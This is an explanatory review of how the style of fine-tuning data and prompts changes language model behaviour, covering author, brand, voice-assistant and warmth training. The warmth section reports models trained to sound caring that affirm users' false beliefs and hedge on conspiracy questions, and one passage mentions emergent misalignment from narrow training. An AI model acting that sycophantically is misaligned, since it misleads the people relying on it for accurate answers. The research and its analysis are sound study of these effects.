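# How the style of training data and prompts shapes language model behaviour

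## What style is and how a model learns it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a large body of text, then use a smaller set of examples or scores for its answers to make it a useful assistant. Along with facts and skills, the model learns a style, which includes how formal to be, how much to write, whether to use lists and which words to favour. People often change this style on purpose. A novelist may want drafts in her own voice, and a company may want its chatbot to sound warmer. The new style frequently appears on subjects that the training examples didn't cover, and other behaviour sometimes changes too. The wording of a prompt can have similar effects without any training.

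### Style and content

Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022), in *From theories on styles to their transfer in text*, a survey of programs that rewrite text from one style into another, define content as what a writer conveys and style as how the writer conveys it. Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises. Three answers might run:

- Plain: "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps."
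- Formal: "Yeast metabolises the available sugars; the gluten network retains the resulting carbon dioxide."
- Chatty: "Okay, so the yeast munches the sugar and burps out gas, and the stretchy dough hangs on to the bubbles!"

A reader learns roughly the same thing from each version, but the formal one names gluten and the chatty one reduces carbon dioxide to "gas". The meaning also shifts in an example from the survey, where "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes "What do you want?", which a customer might well find rude. According to Troiano and colleagues, programs that preserve the meaning of a text usually change its style only slightly, and bold changes tend to make the result hard to read.

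"Style" here covers tone, format, recurring words and register (the level of formality and the social setting that word choice suggests). Writers control some of these features deliberately but, according to the survey, reveal others unintentionally, because age, background and temperament affect how people write. Style is therefore evidence about who is writing, which may be why a tone can bring with it a persona, meaning a consistent character with traits beyond wording.

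The line between style and factual knowledge is also blurry. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) gives four examples that range from a clear matter of style to a false belief about the world: writing in British English, writing as a British person would, answering as a World Cup athlete competing for England, and answering as though England had won the cup.

### How a model learns from text

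A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with real text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a base model that may follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe.

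Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer token by token. Many people use LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, human raters or another program score them, and the algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A trainer can read the style of a supervised dataset before training starts, whereas in RL the style depends on what the scoring favours, which the trainer may discover only afterwards. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

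SFT minimises a quantity known as the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

or, in words, the sum of −log p(next token) over the answer. Training then averages this over all the examples. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula separates style from content. If the training answer opens with "Ahoy" where the model expected "The", the loss grows by the same rule as it would for an unexpected date.

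Much of the unexpected material is stylistic and comes early in an answer. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, compared Llama 2 base models with the chat models Meta made from them. The two differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the base model might begin a solution with a heading and the chat model with "To find". Much of the answer's layout follows from these first words.

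### Why a model picks up a shared feature quickly

For each training example the algorithm computes a gradient, which (up to a sign) is the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly lower the loss on that example. It adds the gradients together and moves the weights accordingly. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this addition explains how neural networks find common patterns. Take two examples, a and b, whose gradients each have one part in common, g_ab, and one part of their own, g_a1 and g_b1. The sum is

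g = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

so the weights move twice as far in the direction that helps both examples.

An idealised case with illustrative numbers shows how strong the effect becomes with more data. Suppose each example's gradient has a shared part of length 1, which represents the style, and an individual part of length 10, which represents that answer's content. Suppose also that the individual parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. The shared parts all point the same way, so over n examples they add up to a length of n. The individual parts add up by Pythagoras's theorem to √(n × 10²), or 10√n.

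| Number of examples | Length of the shared sum | Length of the individual sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 316 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

So a feature that is ten times weaker than the content in any single example matches it at 100 examples and is about three times as strong at 1,000. The shared direction accounts for even more of the fall in loss, about 91% at 1,000 examples, because for a small step the loss falls in proportion to the square of the gradient's length.

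Real training rarely adds up a thousand examples before taking a step. With batches of 32, the shared part in the same illustration is 32 and the individual part is about 57, so the individual part is larger at every step. But its direction changes from batch to batch while the shared part's stays the same, so after about thirty batches the totals resemble the third row of the table. Chatterjee also expected the mechanism to hold for small batches, though he did not prove it.

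He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, scrambled the labels on some of the images, and found that the network learned the correctly labelled images faster. He argued that this happened because their gradients reinforced one another, while those of the images with scrambled labels did not. Later work extended the tests to larger image networks, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses the idea to define an easy example as one whose gradient aligns with those of many others. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that the argument holds only at the very start of training, because a few difficult examples dominate the gradient once the network gets the ordinary ones right. This limit matters less for style, since the argument only needs to explain why a model learns the style early. However, the argument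 is about image classifiers, so applying it to text is an extrapolation.

Measurements on language models fit it reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues took conversations about food, films and similar subjects and rewrote the chatbot's replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on each tone separately, using roughly 500 to 700 conversations for each. On fresh prompts, another model matched the replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about facts in them. They estimated that a tone contains about 5 bits of information, enough to choose one item from a list of 32, while the articles held hundreds of separate facts.

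Zhao and colleagues reject the conclusion that fine-tuning can teach style but not facts. Their two experiments differed in more than subject matter, so they ran a much larger set that varied the amount of information, its type and its format. Questions and answers taught facts far better than articles did, numbers were harder to learn than categories, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. When such factors were held equal, a model learned facts about a persona it was to play no more easily than facts about the outside world. A tone is easy to teach because it contains little information and every example repeats it. The fresh prompts in the tone test came from the same pool of conversations as the training prompts, so the 96.3% result shows that the models learned the tones but is little evidence of whether they would use them with other kinds of prompts.

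### What decides how far a style spreads

Suppose a bakery fine-tunes a model on 1,000 chatty answers about bread. Two rules that fit the data are "always write this way" and "write this way only about bread". The two rules give identical probabilities to every token in the training set, so they have the same loss, and another 10,000 chatty answers about bread would not distinguish them. If all the questions happened to be short, "write this way when the question is short" would fit just as well. This last rule would rest on a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data by accident and that the model learns as a rule.

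The rules predict different behaviour only when a customer asks about something else, such as income tax. The model's response then depends on the scope of the style, meaning the set of situations in which the style appears. The training data alone cannot determine this scope, so other factors must, such as the model's initial weights, the biases of the training algorithm, or the new question's resemblance to the old ones. A style has spread when it appears outside the setting in which it was trained.

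Evidence suggests that models often learn something close to the "always" rule. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including false facts about baking cakes and risky financial advice. The researchers fed random web text to each model and to its original version, then subtracted the activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. The difference contained recognisable traces of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added a magnified copy of the difference to a model's activations while it answered an ordinary request, such as one for a joke, the output resembled the training data in format and general content. They traced the effect to concepts common to all the training samples. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning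 data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect if they had learned to apply the same habit to all text.

Hewitt and colleagues found something closer to the narrow rule. They fine-tuned base models on a single task, such as writing poems from titles or Python code from descriptions, and then gave them all sorts of requests. The poetry-tuned Llama 2 model wrote poems when requests resembled those in training, but it wrote recipes and biographies normally. Training on poems also made it better at general requests. Its answers won 22.9% of comparisons with those of a model given ordinary instruction training, while the base model's answers won 2.4%.

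These results are less contradictory than they look. A pretrained model already has firm expectations about what a recipe looks like, and a poem conflicts with them. A chatty tone conflicts with almost nothing, so it can spread more easily. This explanation is a guess, but there is some direct evidence that the starting model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of data leads to broadly harmful or hostile behaviour. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after narrow fine-tuning from the activations those questions produced before it. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could fit the training data equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They studied harmful behaviour rather than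 tone, but both cases raise the question of how far the effects of narrow training spread.

A possible remedy is to mix in other training data. If the bakery adds plain answers about tax, history and car repair, the "always" rule raises the loss because it makes those answers improbable. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although in some cases the models learned the intended material less well.

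### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The ease of teaching a style led some researchers to suggest that style is most of what an assistant's final training teaches. In May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and answers deliberately uniform in style. They even filtered out first-person answers from one source, the Stack Exchange forums. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and did the same in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

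Judges can mistake style for substance, though. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same month, fine-tuned weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers, and they copied its style almost completely. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitating model also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% after training on the largest dataset. Two answers from ChatGPT itself agreed 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but broad imitation mostly made wrong answers sound right. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score of the model with 7 billion parameters fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation could improve accuracy on a narrow target, since training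 on some 6,000 questions of the same kind as the test raised the score to 22.

The loss of accuracy does not refute the hypothesis, and Gudibande and colleagues agreed that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities. But Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that alignment adds more than style, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew. A Llama 3 model trained on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 46.5% for one trained on 1,000 maths examples. A GPT-4o judge nevertheless preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

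Later tests measured how much style can explain. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base model except the last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. This restyling removed all the toxic and unsafe answers that their tests detected. It recovered 78% of the chat model's gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in maths. In one sample answer, the restyled model set out a shopping sum in neat steps and got all three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894 instead of 694. The steps still helped, since the base model had not multiplied by the quantities.

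How much those percentages matter depends on whether a change to the last layer is a fair definition of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to define it that way. They instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights, counting any data, prompt or added weights as part of the program. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many otherwise difficult tasks. Their results support this claim. The base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school maths problems, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best score could take a much longer program, up to about 6 gigabytes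 in one case. All these lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

The redefinition saves the hypothesis by dropping its claim about style. The hypothesis now concerns how little information is needed to change a model's behaviour, whether its tone or its arithmetic. This is a slight concern for anyone who wants to change only a model's voice, since even a small set of examples holds far more than half a kilobyte and could change other behaviour too.

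## Fine-tuning for a writer's, a brand's or a speaking voice

People who fine-tune a model for style usually want to change how it writes and keep everything else about it the same. A novelist wants drafts that sound like her earlier books, a marketing department wants new emails that match its old ones, and a company with a telephone assistant wants answers that sound natural when a speech program reads them aloud. Researchers have taught models all these styles, sometimes with very little text. Difficulties arise because the text also contains content such as names and facts, and because measurements often can't separate that content from style.

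### An author's voice

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 to write like ten authors, from Samuel Richardson to George Orwell. Their method, StyleTunedLM, needs no pairs of prompts and answers. It takes passages of up to 256 tokens from an author's books and trains a base model to predict each next token, as in pretraining, but it changes only a LoRA adapter (the small added set of weights). The adapter stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

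ΔW = BA

If the full matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices B and A are 32 numbers wide, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. One model can therefore serve many writers, each with their own small file.

The researchers gave each model 100 sentence openings to continue, and a classifier trained to tell the ten authors apart attributed 88% of the continuations to the right one. With five excerpts from the author in the prompt, the original base model reached 69%, and ten excerpts did no better. The chat version of Llama 2, which received only the author's name and a request to imitate the style, reached 26%. One of its attempts at Virginia Woolf contains the line "The wind whispers secrets in my ear". Llama 2's pretraining data probably included most of these books, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the adapters may partly have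 brought out styles the model had already learned, and an unpublished writer would be a harder test.

The models also reused the writers' characters. In a letter by the Woolf model, the boy who falls off his tricycle is Peter Walsh, from *Mrs Dalloway*, and the Wodehouse model's text often included Bingo and Aunt Agatha. To prevent this, the researchers used a program to find personal names and left those tokens out of the loss. For "said Jeeves quietly", the loss would include terms for "said" and "quietly" but not for "Jeeves". The name still serves as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. On prompts designed to elicit names, the share of names that also occurred in the training books fell from 50% to 23% for Wodehouse and from 61% to 45% for Jane Austen.

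Liu and colleagues conclude that leaving out the names barely affects the style, but in their results the classifier's accuracy fell for all ten authors, from an average of 91% to 70%, and for Orwell from 98% to 16%. Yet by simple measures such as sentence length, punctuation and the mix of nouns and verbs, the Orwell model's writing came slightly closer to his. Most likely, the classifier had recognised authors partly by their characters' names, in which case the 88% overstates how much style the models had learned. The models may also have lost some style that these crude measures miss. The method also works only for words that a program can identify, and the Wodehouse model still wrote about bishops and tea after the names were removed.

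Novels contain few requests, so training on them does not teach a model to follow instructions. According to Liu and colleagues, their models struggled with tasks such as writing a story with specified elements, although they did not measure this, and a base model has little of this ability to lose. Their remedy was to train a second adapter on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and merge the two. Stacking the A matrices and placing the B matrices side by side gives a combined change of

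ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

so the model receives both changes at once. With equal weights, the merged Woolf model scored 0.70 for similarity to her style, compared with 0.57 for the instruction adapter alone. The style adapters by themselves averaged 0.95 across the authors, though on different prompts, so merging probably diluted the style considerably. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly moved. Such tests, however, cannot show whether a model writes the story that someone asked for.

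### A brand's voice

Ramu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *StyleAdaptedLM*, did measure how well restyled models follow instructions. Their method also trains an adapter on a base model, but then adds it directly to the ready-made chat version of the same model:

W_merged = W_chat + ΔW_style

The training text included emails by three Enron employees, comments by three Reddit users, news articles from CNN and the BBC, and 1,500 marketing emails from an unnamed company. Each text began with a label that named its source, which removes the need for a second adapter.

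The team tested the models on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed, averaged over five of the voices.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, unchanged | 77.1 | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| Samples of the style in the prompt | 62.4 | 40.3 | 54.4 |
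| Chat model fine-tuned directly | 58.8 | 45.0 | 53.4 |
| StyleAdaptedLM | 72.0 | 48.3 | 64.1 |

The directly fine-tuned models lost between 13 and 18 points, and the merged models lost between 5 and 9. Ramu and colleagues suggest that merging does less damage because the adapter's change is small enough for the chat model to absorb, but they did not test this. The form of the training data may matter just as much. For direct fine-tuning, they left the instruction blank and used a piece of the corpus as the answer, which in effect teaches a chat model that its output need not depend on a request. Real requests paired with answers in the brand's voice might do less harm, but few companies have such data.

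The prompts with samples also lost many points, because the models tended to imitate the samples instead of following the instruction. The models still matched the style very well. A classifier scored the prompted Llama model's resemblance to the Enron employee Jeff Dasovich at 0.97 out of 1 and the merged model's at 0.94. For the marketing emails, the prompted model scored 0.98 and the merged model 0.99.

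A copywriter with more than ten years at the company preferred the merged model's emails and gave most of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The copywriter's complaint about one prompted email, "I can tell the LLM doesn't understand the subject matter", concerned product knowledge rather than tone. The merged model had trained on 1,500 emails about those products. Similarly, the model trained on Dasovich's emails could describe his job at Enron, while the prompted model did not identify him. Ramu and colleagues count this as an advantage but warn that a corpus can also pass on outdated information. For example, a model trained on a shop's old emails may repeat expired offers.

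The models also used the style when nobody asked for it, so they seem to have learned something close to a rule to always write that way. When asked for an article on the benefits of "humour", the CNN-trained model wrote "humor", and the BBC-trained model made the opposite change when the request used the American spelling. Even when the source labels were left out of training, the Llama model's articles passed as CNN's 88% of the time, compared with 92% with labels.

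### A spoken tone for voice assistants

Companies usually set a voice assistant's tone with a list of instructions in the system prompt. Marquardt and Brule (2025) complain in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* that such lists become hard to maintain as they grow, and that ordinary chatbot answers sound like a blog post or an encyclopedia when read aloud. They tested whether fine-tuning works better. Their sponsor, Restack, sells software for running customised models, so it had an interest in the result.

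They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write 10,000 questions and answers based on Wikipedia and then to rewrite the answers in a conversational tone. An answer about a closed swimming pool, for example, now began "Well, the pool closed down in 1967". They kept 1,000 pairs for testing and trained three models on up to 9,000 others: Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. To measure the tone they used the Flesch reading-ease score:

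score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Short sentences and short words raise the score. A text with ten words per sentence scores about 70 if its words average 1.5 syllables, and about 53 if they average 1.7. An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60.

The untuned models received a system prompt that asked for a natural spoken tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, and 23% to 46% of their answers passed. After fine-tuning on all 9,000 examples, with a shorter prompt that still asked for a conversational tone, about 97% to 98% passed.

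This is a large difference, but the comparison favours fine-tuning. Marquardt and Brule included a rewritten answer in the training data only if it scored at least 75 on the same Flesch scale, so the tuned models learned from text selected for high scores. They also tried only one detailed system prompt, which had no sample answers. The score is also a poor guide to how natural an answer sounds. When asked about a method of releasing software, the prompted GPT-4.1-mini gave three short, clear sentences, which failed with a score of 43 because of words such as "automates" and "deployment". The tuned version called the method "pretty handy" and scored 75. Many listeners might prefer the tuned answer, but Marquardt and Brule did not ask any listeners.

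One hundred examples were enough for the two OpenAI models, which reached 91% and 90%, but the small Llama model passed 90% in only 3 of 18 configurations. In the others it ranged from 23% to 78%. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 32 allow at most about twenty updates to the weights, so the learning rate, which scales each update, matters a great deal. All three successful configurations used the highest rate. At the lowest rate, with the frozen weights in their usual 16-bit form, the model reached at most 51% even with 9,000 examples.

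To check whether training had preserved the content of the answers, Marquardt and Brule used an embedding model to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the expected one. The similarity rose slightly after training. This check can miss a wrong date or name, and the study did not test any other abilities.

### Setting a style by degrees

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model one fixed amount of a style. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, added a dial. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the same requests but with answers in opposite styles, for instance concise and verbose, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's gives what they call a style vector. If θ₋ stands for the concise model's weights and θ₊ for the verbose model's, the new weights are

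θ = θ₋ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

A λ of 0 gives the concise model, 1 gives the verbose one and 0.5 gives something in between. Values below 0 or above 1 go beyond anything in the training data.

An idealised calculation shows why subtraction might isolate the style. Suppose both copies start from weights θ₀ and training changes each of them in two ways: a shared change c, from learning to answer these requests, and a change for the style, s₊ or s₋. Then

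θ₊ − θ₋ = (θ₀ + c + s₊) − (θ₀ + c + s₋) = s₊ − s₋

and the shared part cancels. Nothing guarantees that changes to a real network add up so neatly, and Wang and colleagues say that a full mathematical explanation is still missing.

The dial worked well in practice. One request was to list two adjectives that describe a teacher. With vocabulary set to the easy extreme, the answer was "smart and caring", and the whole response averaged 1.12 syllables per word. At the difficult extreme, the answer included "an exemplary pedagogue", and the average rose to 2.31. The two fine-tuned models averaged 1.60 and 1.94, so both values lie outside their range. The method also adjusted length, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness.

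The researchers then added the vectors to a different model, the official chat version of Qwen2.5-3B, and tested it on ordinary requests and school maths problems. They had removed maths and code from the data behind the vectors, so the maths problems tested whether a style carries over to a subject outside its training. It did, but more weakly. The vectors changed the vocabulary of maths answers 44% as much as in the original experiments, their length 38% as much, and their sentence complexity 29% as much. On ordinary requests, the vectors had between 51% and 123% of their original effect.

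Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker because the chat model starts from a neutral style rather than from one extreme, which leaves less room for change, and because a maths solution allows less variation than a conversation. Both reasons are plausible, and the first would also apply to ordinary requests. Neither implies that the model had learned to use the style only in conversation.

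Adjusting one feature can also change another. The length vector, for example, changed sentence complexity as well. The researchers chose the pairs that interfered with each other least for their demonstrations of combined styles.

### When the voice was nobody's choice

Somebody chose the style in all these cases, but training data written by a model can bring in a style that nobody wanted. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a larger model's summaries of news articles, and then to prefer them to summaries written by people. The smaller model's summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all began "The article discusses" and continued with sentences about what the author advises or describes.

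The articles were unrelated to one another, but they all came from the same news collection as the training articles, so the template's appearance across them doesn't show that the style spread to unrelated subjects. The smaller model copied the template at almost exactly the rate found in its training data. It used the template in about 10% of its summaries, and the larger model used it in 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% in summaries by people and in those of a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

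The 10% counts only exact matches, and a broader measure suggests a larger effect. Karouzos and colleagues had each model summarise the same article 16 times and measured how much the versions differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 for a model fine-tuned on people's summaries of Reddit posts, and 0.07 to 0.08 for models that learned to prefer the machine-written ones. Ratings from a GPT-5-nano judge showed only an improvement, not this loss of variety. The judge preferred the template-prone model's summaries to the human references 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a similar model trained on Reddit posts.

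The same study contains a more likely case of style spreading to other topics. Models trained on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers tended to answer cooking questions like engineers. Asked about the vegetables under a roast turkey, one model explained how they stop fat from smoking and catching fire. A judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong field's style lowered these models' win rates by 3 to 4 points, but it also lowered the score of a model fine-tuned on real answers from a cooking forum by 3.5 points. Engineering style alone therefore can't explain the drop, so the evidence for this spread is mostly a few examples.

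Fine-tuning on short answers can also make a model less creative. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter chat version of Llama on about 870 questions from the game show *Family Feud*. The aim was for the model to give each answer as often as people do. For example, when asked "Besides books, name something people read", 49 of 100 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo reports that the model remained coherent and useful on unrelated tasks but lost its creative ability.

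Two features of the training answers could explain this result without a learned tone. The answers were only a few words long, so the model may have learned to be brief. They were also the answers that most people would give, and a model that learns to favour the obvious is unlikely to write original stories. Training on the same answers written out as full paragraphs, and on short but unusual ones, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the result is a warning about training a small chat model on very short answers, and provides little evidence about style.

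### How much data, and whether a prompt would do

The amount of text needed to teach a model a style varies widely. When Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 tokens of an author, the classifier recognised the author 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten. The rate rose to 44% at 28,000 tokens, 81% at 56,000 and 88% at 80,000. For the two OpenAI models, 100 of the voice-assistant answers were enough, which is only about 5,400 words if the answer about the swimming pool is typical. An easy conversational tone is much less specific than Orwell's prose, but Liu and colleagues also used a lower learning rate, and because every run made three passes through its data, the smaller sets allowed fewer updates. Some of the apparent need for more text may therefore be a need for more training.

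Uniform data also helps. Karouzos and colleagues found that a tenth of the machine-written summaries worked as well as the full set. With plain supervised fine-tuning, the win rate was 83.7% for the tenth and 83.4% for the full set. This makes it easier to teach a model a style on purpose, but also to teach it one without noticing.

There is less evidence on whether models lose abilities when they are trained to adopt a voice. Only Ramu and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions after training, and even their best method made models worse at it. They found no change on a general knowledge test, but it had just 100 questions. None of the experiments on chosen styles tested whether the new voice made a model more likely to accept a user's mistakes, as training for warmth can.

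Prompts containing samples of a style worked much better than prompts describing it, which did badly for both famous authors and the spoken tone. For the brand and email voices, samples roughly matched fine-tuning, though they made prompts longer and the models followed instructions less closely. The models in these comparisons were small or are now dated, and newer ones probably follow a style prompt more reliably. Before fine-tuning for a voice, it is worth trying a current model with several good samples in the prompt, since a description alone is too weak a baseline to show whether fine-tuning is needed.

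## Training models to sound warm

It may be harder to safely train a model to sound caring than to sound like a newspaper or a novelist. People who want to seem kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend, and a model trained on their text may learn the same habit. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. The models trained to sound warm gave more wrong answers than the originals and more often went along with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call sycophancy. Later researchers found support for parts of this result but dispute how much of the damage warmth itself caused.

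### Making a model warm

The team drew 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over types of request such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite every answer in a warmer tone. They instructed it to keep every fact, add little and write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, an inclusive "we" and sentences that validate the user's feelings. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reproduces the prompt.

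The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on these answers. To follow the change in tone they used a score called SocioT Warmth, which relies on GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compare two probabilities:

warmth = log p(answer | "My friend said") − log p(answer | "The stranger said")

The full score uses several relationships on each side, such as mentors and examiners. It rose steeply during the first two passes over the data and then levelled off, so the team tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

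The test had four sets of questions: 500 on general knowledge (TriviaQA); 500 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); 500 from medical exams (MedQA), reworded to sound like questions about a relative; and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it agreed with the right one. On a sample of answers, its marks matched one human rater's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

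The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives the example of a question about whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model replied that "there are lots of differing opinions out there about the Apollo missions".

### How many more errors

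Before training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points, which Ibrahim and colleagues estimated with a logistic regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × warm + terms for the question set and the model

Here p is the probability of an error, and "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original model. The estimate of β₁ was 0.4266, so warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. A model that was wrong 20% of the time would be wrong almost 28% of the time after the training.

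The paper's summary nevertheless speaks of a rise of 10 to 30 points. That range fits the worse combinations of model and question, not the average. The researchers also asked the questions with an added remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the stakes, and with or without a mistaken belief. This gave 18 versions in all. The preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues lists the gap between the warm and the original model for each version, averaged over the question sets. The gaps run from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and only about a third of them reach 10. Four of the versions matter most here:

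| Rise in errors (percentage points) | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. The press release by Rocher and colleagues confuses percentage points with per cent when it reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". Relative to the original error rates, the average increase was about 60%, so this wording understates the effect.

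The gap changed most when users expressed sadness, for instance by writing that nothing seemed to be going right, and reached an estimated 11.9 points. Sadness widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Anger and happiness had no significant effect, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

When users added a false belief to a question, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm it. In the preprint, the gap between the warm and original models was 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one, so the belief added about 3.4. Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point gap, because the warm models would have made some of the same mistakes without the user's suggestion. When users expressed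 both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points across happiness, anger and sadness. For sadness alone, the last column of the table averages 14.7.

### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations, starting with general ability. Most warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. The exception was the small Llama model, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. A broad loss of knowledge or reasoning is therefore unlikely in the larger models. However, multiple-choice questions leave little room for warmth, so MMLU doesn't measure how well a model recalls facts while writing a friendly paragraph. The small Llama model also had almost no extra errors on plain questions, even though it lost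 the most on MMLU.

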